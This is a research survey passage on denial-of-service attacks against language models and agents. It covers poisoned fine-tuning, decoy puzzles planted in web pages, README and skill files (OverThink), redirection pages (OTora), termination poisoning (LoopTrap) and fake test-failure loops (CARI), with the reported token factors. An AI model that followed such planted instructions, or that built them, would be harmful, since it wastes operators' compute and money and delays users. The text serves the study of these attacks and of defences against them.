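In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to train GPT-4o on ten examples, including one with an extremely long, repetitive answer. The training cost less than a dollar. Afterward, the model answered requests to repeat something with 16,384 tokens, its maximum output, while a version trained on ten clean examples averaged 489. The quality of ordinary answers didn't change, so a customer who tested the model on normal questions would probably not notice the change.

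At the prices and speed used in the previous section, one such reply would cost about 25 cents and take almost three and a half minutes.

A web page could supply the request that sets off the long answer, but only if the agent's operator already runs a poisoned model from an untrustworthy source, since the page can't change a model's training data. Agents on an unmodified commercial model don't have this problem.

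### By asking the model directly

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed ThinkTrap, a method that finds short prompts that draw long replies from a model, without access to the model's internals. It sends the model 20-token strings, measures the length of the replies, and uses the results to choose new strings. The team tested it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens. For four of the models, the search found a string that reached this limit within 10,000 tokens of output. The other four took up to 100,000. At the prices the paper lists, the search cost less than 50 cents per model.

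These results are hard to convert into an amplification factor, because Li and colleagues give lengths as a share of the maximum instead of comparing them with ordinary replies. Also, 10,000 tokens cover only two full-length replies and a few short ones, which leaves little room for searching. Some of these models may simply write at length when they get a confusing string. Li and colleagues could not get long replies from Llama 2, and suggest that early models were unable to write them. But Geiping and colleagues, who had access to the weights of the chat version, got thousands of tokens from it, so the search may have been too weak.

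On a small private server with 16 AI chips, five hostile prompts a minute raised response times up to 100-fold and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. An attacker who plants text on a web page can't control the rate of prompts, because they have to wait for agents to visit.

The strings also transferred badly between models. Li and colleagues found strings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, then tried them on other Llama models, where the replies stayed below 800 tokens. The strings worked better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. A web page aimed at unknown visitors would therefore need strings for several models, and the surrounding text would still be a problem.

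### With page text alone

Plain requests for long output, which anyone can put on a page, did poorly in the older tests, even when they came from the user. Gao and colleagues wrote 125 of them, asking for things such as repeated words, counting and long articles, with target lengths of up to 16,000. Across seven models, the replies averaged less than 2,000 tokens. Some models refused, and others stopped early. Gao and colleagues think the replies were short because a model rarely writes more than the longest answers in its fine-tuning data, and their poisoning experiment supports this. When Dong and colleagues added a request for longer output, six of their seven chat models wrote less than they did for normal prompts.

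All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can write much longer replies, so the limit Gao and colleagues observed has probably risen. But developers now train models to distrust instructions in retrieved text, which should make a request on a page less effective than the same request from a user.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a paper on attacks through chains of tool calls, says that earlier attacks aimed at lengthening output typically worked within a single exchange, through a malicious prompt or text planted in retrieved documents. But no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much an agent writes when a web page contains a plain request for endless text.

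The closest example to a web page drawing out long replies is an attack in *Persistent Billable State*, where a tool that the attacker controlled returned requests for detailed analyses and repeated summaries. A web page reaches the model in much the same way as a tool's result. Zhang and colleagues could calculate a price for only three of these sessions. The middle one cost about 6 cents and the most expensive 81 cents, while clean sessions had a median cost of 1.4 cents. However, the clean sessions involved a different task, and the hostile results also encouraged the agent to call the tool again, so some of the extra cost may have come from additional steps rather than longer replies.

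## How can a page make a model reason for longer without changing its answer?

An attack that lengthens a model's answer is easy to notice, because the user sees the extra text. If the extra tokens are hidden reasoning, the user gets the same short answer and notices only a longer wait.

*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, February 2025) showed that retrieved text can make a model reason for longer without changing its answer. A 2026 revision added newer models and coding agents. In the attack, called OverThink, the attacker plants a decoy problem in a page or file that the model reads while answering an unrelated question. The attacker has to control that text and be able to send test prompts to the target model or a similar one, but doesn't need the model's weights.

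### Puzzle and pretext

If the dishwasher review page contains a long arithmetic puzzle, the model may ignore it because it has nothing to do with dishwashers. Kumar and colleagues found that models also tended to skip a puzzle when the text included an instruction to solve it silently but no reason to do so. The page therefore needs a pretext that makes the puzzle seem relevant to the user's question. One pretext that worked was to make a trivial detail of the answer, such as whether it includes a certain word, depend on the puzzle's result.

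The wording of the attack strongly affects whether the model does the extra work. In one set of examples, the user asked who had committed a murder in a story, and the attack added a puzzle. With the first version, the model called the puzzle inappropriate and solved the murder without it. The second version's puzzle was so long that the model skipped most of the arithmetic and assumed a result. With the third, the model did the whole calculation, even though it began its reasoning by calling the prompt strange.

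In symbols, let *q* be the user's question, *z* the clean page and *z′* the altered page. *R*(*q*, *z′*) is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes when it reads the altered page, and *y* and *y′* are its answers with the clean and the altered page. The attacker looks for the *z′* that maximises

E[*R*(*q*, *z′*) | *y′* ≈ *y*].

The attacker wants the version of the page that makes the model reason longest on average, counting only the runs in which the answer stays about the same. The formula uses an average because the length of a model's reasoning can vary on identical input. Taken literally, the formula would give a high score to a page that usually ruined the answer, as long as the few remaining runs were very long. Kumar and colleagues therefore separately measured accuracy and how well the answer kept to the user's question.

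An attacker can insert the same generic decoy into any page or write one to fit a particular page. When asked what year the first human landed on Mars, a model used 384 reasoning tokens with a clean Wikipedia article, 10,624 with a generic decoy and 5,888 with a decoy written as part of a landing simulation. On the dishwasher page, a tailored decoy might be presented as the calculation behind the running costs. Tailored decoys are harder to filter out, because a filter that removes the puzzle may also remove information the user needs.

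The answer sometimes changes slightly. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly replied that nobody has landed on Mars, then added "in a fun twist, true". A user might find this odd but probably wouldn't guess the reason.

### Why easy steps cost more than hard problems

A problem that people find hard doesn't necessarily make a model reason for long. Kumar and colleagues compared six kinds of problem on OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and on DeepSeek-R1. Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1, which used 17,092 tokens on Sudoku and 12,595 on the Olympiad problems.

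Kumar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how easily a model can check its own work. In a Sudoku, it can compare each number with the row, column and box. If it finds a clash, it goes back and tries another number, and each retry uses more tokens. In an Olympiad problem, it often can't tell whether a step has brought it closer to a proof, so it has less reason to go back. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

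For most experiments, the team used Markov decision process problems, which took 14,932 tokens on average. Each problem describes a small set of states, with a reward for each move between them and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.75, for example, rewards of 4, 2 and 8 are worth 4 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 10. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a problem with several states and long sequences of moves contains dozens of them.

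A laborious puzzle lengthens reasoning much more than an irrelevant sentence does. In a small comparison on o1, adding a stray remark, such as one about how much cats sleep, raised reasoning from 920 to 1,610 tokens, while OverThink's puzzle raised it to 13,500.

Results from newer models also fit the hypothesis. In *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested ExtendAttack, which encodes characters in the user's question as numbers that the model has to decode. The decoding is easy but tedious. Average reasoning rose from 1,253 to 6,363 tokens on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 4,139 to 19,082 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, a web page can't rewrite the user's question, and Mou and colleagues didn't test encoded text in a page.

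### What one decoy adds

Kumar and colleagues tested a generic decoy on nine models. They used 100 questions from FreshQA, which come with long Wikipedia articles, 100 from SQuAD, which come with short Wikipedia passages, and 150 from MuSR, which ask the model to draw conclusions from a story. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for FreshQA and SQuAD.

| Model | FreshQA, clean | FreshQA, with decoy | Factor | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, with decoy | Factor |
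|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| o3-mini | 560 | 2,180 | 4 | 140 | 4,900 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 390 | 3,680 | 9 | 100 | 3,310 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6 | 150 | 2,940 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 6 | 220 | 4,450 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13 | 160 | 6,120 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5 | 140 | 2,870 | 20 |
| Grok | 960 | 10,590 | 11 | about 430 | 11,730 | 27 |
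| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 3 | 260 | 3,490 | 13 |

(The paper appears to have swapped o4-mini's clean figures between the two sets. The table puts them back.)

The 46-fold increase is the paper's best-known result, but it is that large in large part because the baseline was only 160 tokens. Across FreshQA, SQuAD and the three kinds of MuSR story, o1 averaged 160 to 1,300 tokens without the decoy and 7,150 to 7,710 with it. The decoy added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens on average across all five.

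At the illustrative price and speed used earlier, 7,000 reasoning tokens cost about 10 cents and take almost a minute and a half. That is a large increase for a chatbot answering one short question. It would add a little under 25% to the cost of the 45-cent, 20-step agent run, if the model solved the puzzle only once. The decoy takes only about 330 tokens, so a limit on page size would not stop it.

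Accuracy changed little in most cases. On FreshQA and SQuAD it rose or fell by at most five percentage points, except for Grok, which fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. Results on MuSR were more mixed. Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries dropped from 80% to 66%, a difference of seven stories out of fifty that could partly be due to chance.

The attack had relatively little effect on DeepSeek-R1 on MuSR, where the model averaged 600–710 tokens with the decoy puzzle and 310–440 without it. These averages don't show whether the model started the puzzle and soon gave up, or ignored it in most runs and solved it in a few.

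The team also used a language model to write new variants of the decoy and kept the ones that consumed the most tokens. On 50 FreshQA questions, the best tailored decoy made GPT-5 use 15,500 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,600 for the generic one. The paper reports this as a 27.7-fold increase, but its baseline of 640 tokens without a decoy gives a factor of 24. For DeepSeek-R1, the factor was 23, but the attack became easier to notice. The model's score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 80%, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%.

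Decoys also transfer between models better than the jumbled strings in the previous section, probably because any capable model can read a puzzle in plain language. Decoys developed on o1 multiplied DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12, and those developed on DeepSeek-R1 multiplied o1's by 11.4. Decoys developed on the smaller o1-mini multiplied o1's reasoning by only 2.9. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model a visiting agent uses, though the effect will vary.

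Lowering a model's reasoning effort reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. A decoy raised o1's reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens at low effort and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. These are increases of about 14 and 13 times, but under attack o1 used about half as many tokens at low effort as at high.

Pictures had a weaker effect. Kumar and colleagues asked simple questions about photographs of subjects such as apples and cats, then asked them again about busier versions with extra charts, unusual art styles or text in other languages. Reasoning rose from 900 to 2,000 tokens on GPT-5, from 1,200 to 1,800 on Claude Sonnet 5 and from 1,400 to 3,800 on Kimi K2.6. The test used only fifteen altered images, and a person would see the additions.

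Some larger factors in the literature aren't comparable with these. *ReasoningBomb*, another attack on reasoning models, has a published ratio of 286.7, but according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), this compares the length of the model's output with that of the attacker's prompt. The attack used 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary questions. The survey also describes RA-ICA, which is closer to OverThink and plants documents in the collection that an application searches. It multiplied token use by up to 13.1 without changing the answers, but the attacker must first get the application to accept and retrieve the documents.

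### Decoys in coding agents

In the question-answering tests, the model receives its text directly. Kumar and colleagues also tested three complete coding agents on small tasks, such as writing a blackjack game. They put the decoy in a README file (the introduction to a software project), in the project's code, or in a skill file (instructions for a particular kind of task). Each type of file had 30 clean and 30 altered samples. The pretext for solving the puzzle was that its result would determine a minor feature of the program, such as a colour or shape.

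| Agent and model | Location of decoy | Output tokens | Reasoning tokens | Reasoning factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | none | 2,657 | 186 | 1 |
| | README | 8,955 | 729 | 3.9 |
| | code | 7,471 | 752 | 4.0 |
| | skill file | 9,929 | 795 | 4.3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | none | 2,495 | 225 | 1 |
| | README | 6,464 | 319 | 1.4 |
| | code | 5,314 | 253 | 1.1 |
| | skill file | 10,545 | 622 | 2.8 |
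| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | none | 182 | 722 | 1 |
| | README | 403 | 8,716 | 12.1 |
| | code | 1,398 | 7,269 | 10.1 |
| | skill file | 389 | 9,175 | 12.7 |

The programs passed all their tests in every condition. The highest average factor is 12.7, although the paper's abstract gives 17.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code resists the attack better than the others. That holds for reasoning tokens, but Codex and Claude Code did much of the extra work outside their reasoning, by writing files to solve the puzzle. If the two columns don't overlap, the decoy in the skill file added about 7,900 tokens for Codex, 8,400 for Claude Code and 8,700 for OpenCode, so all three used nearly the same number of extra tokens. With the decoy in the README, the placement most like an ordinary web page, Claude Code did resist the attack best, using about 4,100 extra tokens compared with 6,800 for Codex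 and 8,200 for OpenCode.

### Sending the agent to a second page

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to make an agent reason for longer at every later step as well. A short piece of text in something the agent reads, such as a product listing, leads it to open a page the attacker controls. That page contains a laborious problem and general instructions about how to reason from then on. The instructions stay in the context, so they can keep affecting the agent after it returns to its original task.

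Using two pages helps an attacker who can add only a little text to someone else's site. A harness may shorten or summarise a long shopping page and lose part of a puzzle, but a short piece of text is more likely to survive. The attacker's own page can contain just the puzzle and the instructions.

In a simulated online shop, the attack increased the time an agent running on LLaMA-3.1-70B took per task from 30 to 325 seconds. The agent wrote 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, and its accuracy was 96%, compared with 95% without the attack. The time rose from 28 to 310 seconds with GPT-OSS-120B and from 18 to 170 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 9.1 and 5.1 times as many reasoning tokens, respectively. Li and colleagues counted the visible thoughts and actions the agent wrote at each step, not hidden reasoning. Each test used 50 tasks, too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

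The lasting instructions made less difference than one might expect. On LLaMA, a generic puzzle without them took 265 seconds and raised reasoning 7.8-fold. A version the team optimised without regard to the task raised it 10.2-fold, but the agent took up that puzzle in only 60% of runs, compared with 92% for the full attack. This reliability was the full attack's main advantage over that version. If the reported factors count only runs in which the agent took up the puzzle, the expected factors across all runs are about 6.5 for that version and 9.0 for the full attack.

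These figures also assume that the agent has already opened the attacker's page. With access to the model's weights, Li and colleagues got the shopping agent to open it in 94–95% of attempts by planting text in what the agent read. Their additional experiments with LLaMA in the same shop gave lower rates, between 74% and 90%. Without the weights, the rate was 55% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After opening the page, GPT-3.5 Turbo started working on the puzzle 82% of the time, so the whole attack succeeded in about 48% of attempts.

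Even this may overstate the attack's effect on a public web page, because Li and colleagues normally optimised the attack for each task, which someone publishing a page wouldn't know in advance. When they reused an attack from one shopping task on 50 others, it worked 31% of the time on LLaMA and 19% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Successful runs used 7.6 and 3.8 times as much reasoning, respectively. The formula for expected factors gives about 3.0 and 1.5 per visit.

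Moving the attack to another model had a similar effect. An attack optimised on LLaMA worked 26% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 21% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper doesn't report how well the attack works when both the task and the commercial model are new, a situation an attacker would often face.

Preparing the attack also costs money. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the text that leads the agent to the second page took 4,310 calls and $9.75. Optimising the second page took another 900 runs of the agent and almost 19 million tokens. This is affordable, but an attacker who repeated it for every task could easily spend more than the victim. Kumar and colleagues similarly criticise OTora for depending on repeated optimisation against a live agent.

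The agent must also be able to open pages outside the shop. Li and colleagues gave it a tool for this, but a real shopping assistant might not have one. Both teams also tested defences, many of which either missed the attack or made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

### Are better reasoners more exposed?

Kumar and colleagues argue that models have become more vulnerable with each generation. On FreshQA with a generic decoy, OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 (August 2025) used 3,610, which is 1.7 times as many, although the paper's text gives 1.3. Among Anthropic's models, the figure rose 2.3-fold, from 1,710 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to 3,900 for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

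Whether newer OpenAI models use more tokens under attack depends on which models and questions are compared. Averaged over the five tasks, attacked runs used about 7,400 tokens on o1, 4,200 on o3-mini, 3,600 on o4-mini and 4,600 on GPT-5. The older o1 used more than GPT-5 on every task, and on SQuAD, o3-mini also used more than GPT-5 (4,900 compared with 2,940).

The comparison with Claude 3.7 doesn't isolate the decoy's effect on Fable 5. The models belong to different product lines, and if Fable 5 normally reasons longer, some of the increase may not come from the decoy. Kumar and colleagues also say that Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much per token, but they appear to compare its output price of $50 per million tokens with Claude 3.7's input price of $3, which overstates the difference.

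OTora's results don't clearly support the argument. The attack affected LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B more than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but reasoning increased slightly more in LLaMA, which isn't a specialised reasoning model, than in GPT-OSS, which is. The difference may reflect how closely a model follows instructions in a page.

The effect varied widely in tests of newer models. Mou and colleagues tested an attack they call OverThinking, after Kumar and colleagues' paper, on 210 tasks, mostly mathematics and programming. It increased the total of reasoning and output tokens by only 5% on Qwen 3.5 Plus, from 4,017 to 4,225, but multiplied the total by 2.0 on GPT-5 nano, 2.2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.2 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it rose from 4,445 to 14,364. They put the attack text in the prompt instead of a web page. They describe the text as encouraging longer reasoning, so it may not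 have contained a decoy problem.

The factors are low partly because the tasks were difficult and already needed thousands of tokens without the attack. On one easier task, the same attack raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's token use from 124 to 17,483, a factor of 141. On the difficult tasks, it added only 200 tokens on Qwen but almost 10,000 on DeepSeek. Two recent reasoning models can therefore differ far more than the generations Kumar and colleagues compared.

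Decoys can even shorten a model's output. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of OverThink on mathematics problems with three fairly small open models. Average output ranged from about half to seven times the normal length. The generic decoy shortened output in seven of the nine combinations of model and problem set. Perhaps the models treated the decoy as the problem to solve and finished it quickly, but the averages can't confirm this.

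The same paper's own attack lengthened output much more but didn't preserve the answers. It uses the model's weights to find a 20-token string that makes the model keep expressing doubt. On simple arithmetic problems, output from a 7-billion-parameter model grew from 424 to 13,346 tokens, while the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%. Miao and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to replies that reached the output limit before giving an answer, so a user would notice many of these failures.

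These experiments don't show that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. A stronger model may finish a long puzzle that a weaker one would abandon, but it may also solve the puzzle in fewer tokens, write a short program for it or identify it as irrelevant to the user's question. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same decoy in the same harness, then record how often each model attempts it and how many tokens it uses when it does.

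## How can a page keep an agent from finishing its task?

A decoy problem makes a single model call longer, while termination poisoning adds steps by convincing the agent that its task is unfinished. Termination poisoning is possible because the model, rather than the software around it, usually decides when a task is done, and it makes that decision after reading the page.

### How an agent decides to stop

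In most agent software, the loop ends when the model's reply contains no further actions to run. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes a run that continues until Claude replies with text alone, unless the developer sets limits. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes nearly the same loop, which ends when the model produces a final output.

A reply without an action doesn't always mean that the model has judged the task complete. GitHub's *Agent loop*, which documents the Copilot coding agent, therefore distinguishes a mechanical signal that the loop has ended from a separate signal that the model sends to mark the task complete. Developers can't fully rely on the model's signal, because models sometimes finish without sending it. Copilot makes no hidden extra call to check whether the task is complete.

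Other agents ask the model directly whether it has reached its goal. A few use an outside check, such as a software test, a comparison with a known answer or a person's approval. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of termination poisoning, states that the vast majority of production systems rely on the model's own judgement or stop when it takes no further action.

Both of these depend on text the agent has read. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has filled in its table of three dishwashers. Its context now contains the user's request, the finished table and the review site's claim that a comparison must cover the whole catalogue. The software has no counter recording that all three models are done. The model writes what seems to follow from this text, so the loop continues if the claim makes another search seem more appropriate than an answer.

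An outside check can decide whether a task is finished so that the model doesn't have to, but few web tasks have one. A program can test whether code produces the right output, but it can't easily test whether a dishwasher comparison is thorough enough. The check also has to be out of the attacker's reach, which it wasn't in an attack on coding agents described below.

Most harnesses also have a fixed limit as a backstop, but some don't. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned. One was in a project called bisheng, where the code keeps calling the model until the model stops requesting web searches. Another was in a customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model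 returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for a real one and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

Hou and colleagues found these flaws by analysing code and did not attack the projects through web pages. Their scan also left out agents that make no progress for reasons that don't show in the code. Termination poisoning can cause this kind of failure, so the low percentage is weak evidence of how many agents are vulnerable to it.

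### Moving the finish line

Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can plant text in something the agent reads and knows roughly what kind of task the agent has. The attacker can't see or change the agent's instructions or watch it work. The study mainly measures the amplification factor in steps.

They wrote ten kinds of planted text, in four groups. False progress signals misstate how much of the task is complete. Appeals to bias use pressures that work on people, such as deference to authority, reluctance to waste effort already spent, and the wish to do as experts do. A third group changes the structure of the task so that every check requires another or the parts depend on each other in a circle. False rewards praise the agent for continuing or give its work a disappointing score.

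The team tried all ten on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to combine skills such as searching the web and working with files. They ran each combination five times on each of eight models, which made 3,000 attacked runs per model. Simulated tools supplied the search results and web pages.

On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as normal. GLM-5 was the least affected model, averaging 1.31 times as many, and GPT-4o-mini the most, averaging 3.50. (One passage in the paper names different extremes, but these are from its full results.) The table shows the average for each group of texts.

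| Manipulation | Average factor | Most affected model | Least affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False progress signals | 2.34 | GPT-4o (3.77) | GLM-5 (1.32) |
| Appeals to bias | 2.45 | Grok-4 (3.55) | GLM-5 (1.51) |
| Altered task structure | 2.06 | Grok-4 (3.74) | Kimi K2 Thinking (0.92) |
| False rewards | 2.47 | Grok-4 (3.74) | GLM-5 (1.27) |

The groups differ less than the models do. Kimi K2 Thinking took 2.8 times as many steps when the text claimed authority, but when the text set up circular dependencies, it finished slightly sooner than normal. So an attacker who doesn't know which model will read the page can't be sure that a given text will work. Combining several texts on one page might help, but the team tested them only one at a time.

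### Why checkable answers help

The effect also depended on the kind of task. Text that claimed authority produced a factor of 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics. Praise produced 3.71 on history and 1.68 on science. Xu and colleagues attribute these differences to how easily the agent can confirm that it has finished. After solving an equation, it can substitute the answer and check that the two sides match. If they do, it has little reason to believe a claim that the work is only partly complete. A question about the causes of a historical event has no such test, and there is always another source to consult.

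This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Each category contained only eight to ten tasks, and the team didn't vary checkability while keeping everything else the same. General-knowledge questions also held up comparatively well, perhaps because a single reliable source can settle many of them.

GAIA questions have short, specific answers, so even the history tasks had a fairly clear end. People often give web agents vaguer tasks. A request to find the best dishwasher for a small kitchen has no answer that the agent can verify, so a page could more easily keep it searching.

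### Texts adapted to the task

The fixed texts sometimes fit their tasks poorly. One referred to a task by its benchmark number instead of its subject, and GPT-4o took only one more step than normal.

LoopTrap is also the name of a program that Xu and colleagues built to write more effective planted texts. It first asks the agent four trivial questions, each with and without planted text, to find out what kind of manipulation affects it most. GPT-4o, for example, normally needed two steps to name the largest ocean, but took eight when the text asked it to verify its own verification. The program then writes a text for the actual task, tries it on the agent, studies the record of any failure and revises the text.

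With these adapted texts, the average factor rose to 3.57 in steps and 3.93 in tokens. The highest factor in any run was 25, but the paper doesn't identify the model or task. Gemini 3 Pro had seemed fairly resistant, with an average of 1.74, but it rose to 4.31, the highest of the eight models. GLM-5 went from 1.31 to 2.61. So a model that ignores standard attack texts may still be vulnerable to one written for it.

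In one example, GPT-4o had to find the two countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations whose capitals are farthest apart, which normally took six steps. The adapted text divided the question into phases and asked for the distances between all the capitals, with several sources for each. The agent spent 17 steps searching websites for a table of distances, then gave up and used the capitals' coordinates instead. It took 24 steps in all and gave the same answer as with the generic text.

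A stranger's web page would probably be less effective than these averages suggest. The program knew the exact question and could read the agent's record after each failure, although the attacker described in the study can't watch the agent work. It also had 20 rounds per task, with up to three attempts in each. It at least doubled the number of steps in 86.3% of the combinations of agent and task, but a combination counted as a success if any round worked, so this figure isn't the chance that a single visit to a page will succeed.

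Two simpler methods better indicate what such a page might achieve. Choosing one of the ten fixed texts at random gave an average factor of 2.14, and asking GPT-4o to write a text for the specific task, without the rest of the program, gave 2.55.

### What the simulated tools leave unproven

Xu and colleagues used simulated tools so that broken links, login pages and changes to real websites wouldn't obscure the effect of the planted text. This makes planted texts easier to compare, but it also removes most of the obstacles an attacker would face. On the real web, the agent has to find the page and choose to open it, and the planted text has to remain after the harness converts and shortens the page.

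Simulated searches may also keep an agent going longer than real ones, because they can always produce another plausible source. A real search might return the same few pages again or settle the question. The simulated results were also sometimes inconsistent. One task asked about a catastrophe in a 2008 news article. In one run, the search results led the agent to the Tunguska explosion of 1908, and in another to a propane explosion in Toronto. The agent gave different answers in the two runs, and the search results may also account for some of the difference in length.

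The simulated pages were probably short, judging by the token counts. In the printed examples, the agents normally finished in four to six steps. In the earlier cost example, the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step, so going from 5 steps to 18 would multiply the tokens read by about seven. The measured token count rose by a factor of only 3.93. Either the simulated tools returned much less text than real pages would, or the count leaves out some of the rereading.

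It is also unclear from the study whether the same text would add a fixed number of steps to a longer task or multiply its steps by the same factor. A factor of 3.57 adds about 13 steps to a five-step task. If the text also added 13 steps to the 20-step run from the earlier example, the cost with caching would rise from 45 cents to about 86 cents. If it multiplied the steps by 3.57, the run would take 71 steps and cost about $2.64.

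The paper describes the loops as unbounded, but the agent eventually gave an answer in every attacked run that the paper prints in full. The test had a step budget, so some of the other runs may have ended when they reached it. All eight models have successors, which may respond differently to the same texts.

### A test that keeps failing

In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced much larger factors by attacking the outside check. A developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a small to-do-list program. The test sends requests to an attacker-controlled backend that stores the program's data. When the test fails, the backend returns an error message with a false explanation and a repair procedure. The message also describes the next several dozen failures as a normal part of the repair. The agent follows the procedure and reruns the test, which fails with the same message.

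The attacker can choose how many rounds to ask for. The team tried 50 and 100 rounds with five models, in a harness with no step limit, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed every round. The token figures below come from the Python version of the program. The success rates are for 100 rounds and cover versions in four programming languages, with 60 trials per model.

| Model | Tokens, normal run | Tokens, 50 rounds | Tokens, 100 rounds | Factor at 100 rounds | Success rate |
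|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,500 | 1.23 million | 2.7 million | 491 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,200 | 1.46 million | 3.5 million | 561 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,100 | 1.60 million | 4.0 million | 783 | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3,700 | 1.88 million | 4.9 million | 1,340 | 88% |
| Codestral-2508 | 9,500 | 13.2 million | 45.0 million | 4,755 | 92% |

Across the five models, a normal run averaged 6,000 tokens and a successful 100-round attack averaged 12.0 million, about 2,000 times as many. Codestral accounts for most of the tokens used under attack. The other four models averaged 3.8 million, roughly 740 times their normal amount.

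These averages include only successful attacks, which made up 85.3% of all attempts. Attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded least often, between 33% and 60% of the time depending on the programming language. On the Python program, the attack worked against this model in 8 of 15 trials. If a failed attack costs no more than a normal run, the expected factor there is still about 260.

The factors are large partly because the normal task was tiny. At the illustrative input prices used earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.5 million tokens would cost about $1 if nearly all of them were cached and $10.50 if none were. Codestral's 45 million would cost between $13.50 and $135. A developer would notice the delay, but a single incident wouldn't ruin a company.

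The results also show the cost of rereading a growing context. Doubling the number of rounds multiplied token use by between 2.2 and 3.4. If each round had cost the same, the factor would have been 2. Since the attacker sets the number of rounds and the harness had no limit, even 100 rounds isn't a natural maximum. (How well step budgets contain such runs is the subject of a later section.)

The attack also worked on two commercial coding agents in their default settings, succeeding in 7 of 15 trials on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 12 of 15 on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the research harness, the same models completed the loop in 8 and 14 of 15 trials on the same program. With so few trials, the slightly lower rates in the commercial products may be due to chance.

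An attack from an ordinary web page would probably succeed less often than one from a live service. Fu and colleagues tested this with three other attacks, which tried to make the agent reveal account information, send out a secret key or change file permissions. They put the same text in a document, a log file and an error message that responded directly to the agent's action. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time from the document, 35.6% from the log and 93.3% from the error message. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

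A page that an agent only reads is most like the document. However, agents may be more suspicious of a request for a secret key than of a request to try again, so the gap could be smaller for attacks that only waste time. An attacker who runs a whole website can also respond to each action, for example with a booking form that rejects every submission and prompts the agent to try again. Fu and colleagues didn't test websites, but such a form would give the agent much the same kind of feedback as their failing service.

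### Repeating, drifting and spawning

A loop in which the agent repeats one action uses fewer tokens per step than one in which it keeps finding new things to read, and the two look different in an operator's log. We can compare them starting from the end of the earlier 20-step run, when the agent has read 580,000 tokens in total, its context has grown to 50,000 tokens, and it should write its answer.

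Suppose the agent has to confirm the price of one dishwasher, but the shop's page always shows a notice that the price is still loading. The agent reloads the page 60 times. Each attempt adds about 200 tokens to the context, but the model processes the entire context again each time, so the reloads add 3.4 million input tokens in total. That makes the run's input almost seven times as large as it should be. An operator who looked at the log would see the problem at once, because the agent keeps repeating the same request.

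The attack on coding agents is a slightly longer version of this pattern, since the agent alternates between a repair and a test. Chen and colleagues produced the same pattern by intercepting an agent's tool calls before the tools ran and returning a false timeout error each time, which encouraged the agent to retry. A web page can't intercept calls to other tools, but its server can fail to respond properly to requests for its own pages.

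An early attack also tried to stop agents from finishing by making them repeat an action. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) ended the user's request with an instruction to repeat the previous action. In 144 simulated test cases, this raised the share of tasks the agent failed to complete from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. They measured failures instead of extra tokens, so they report no amplification factor.

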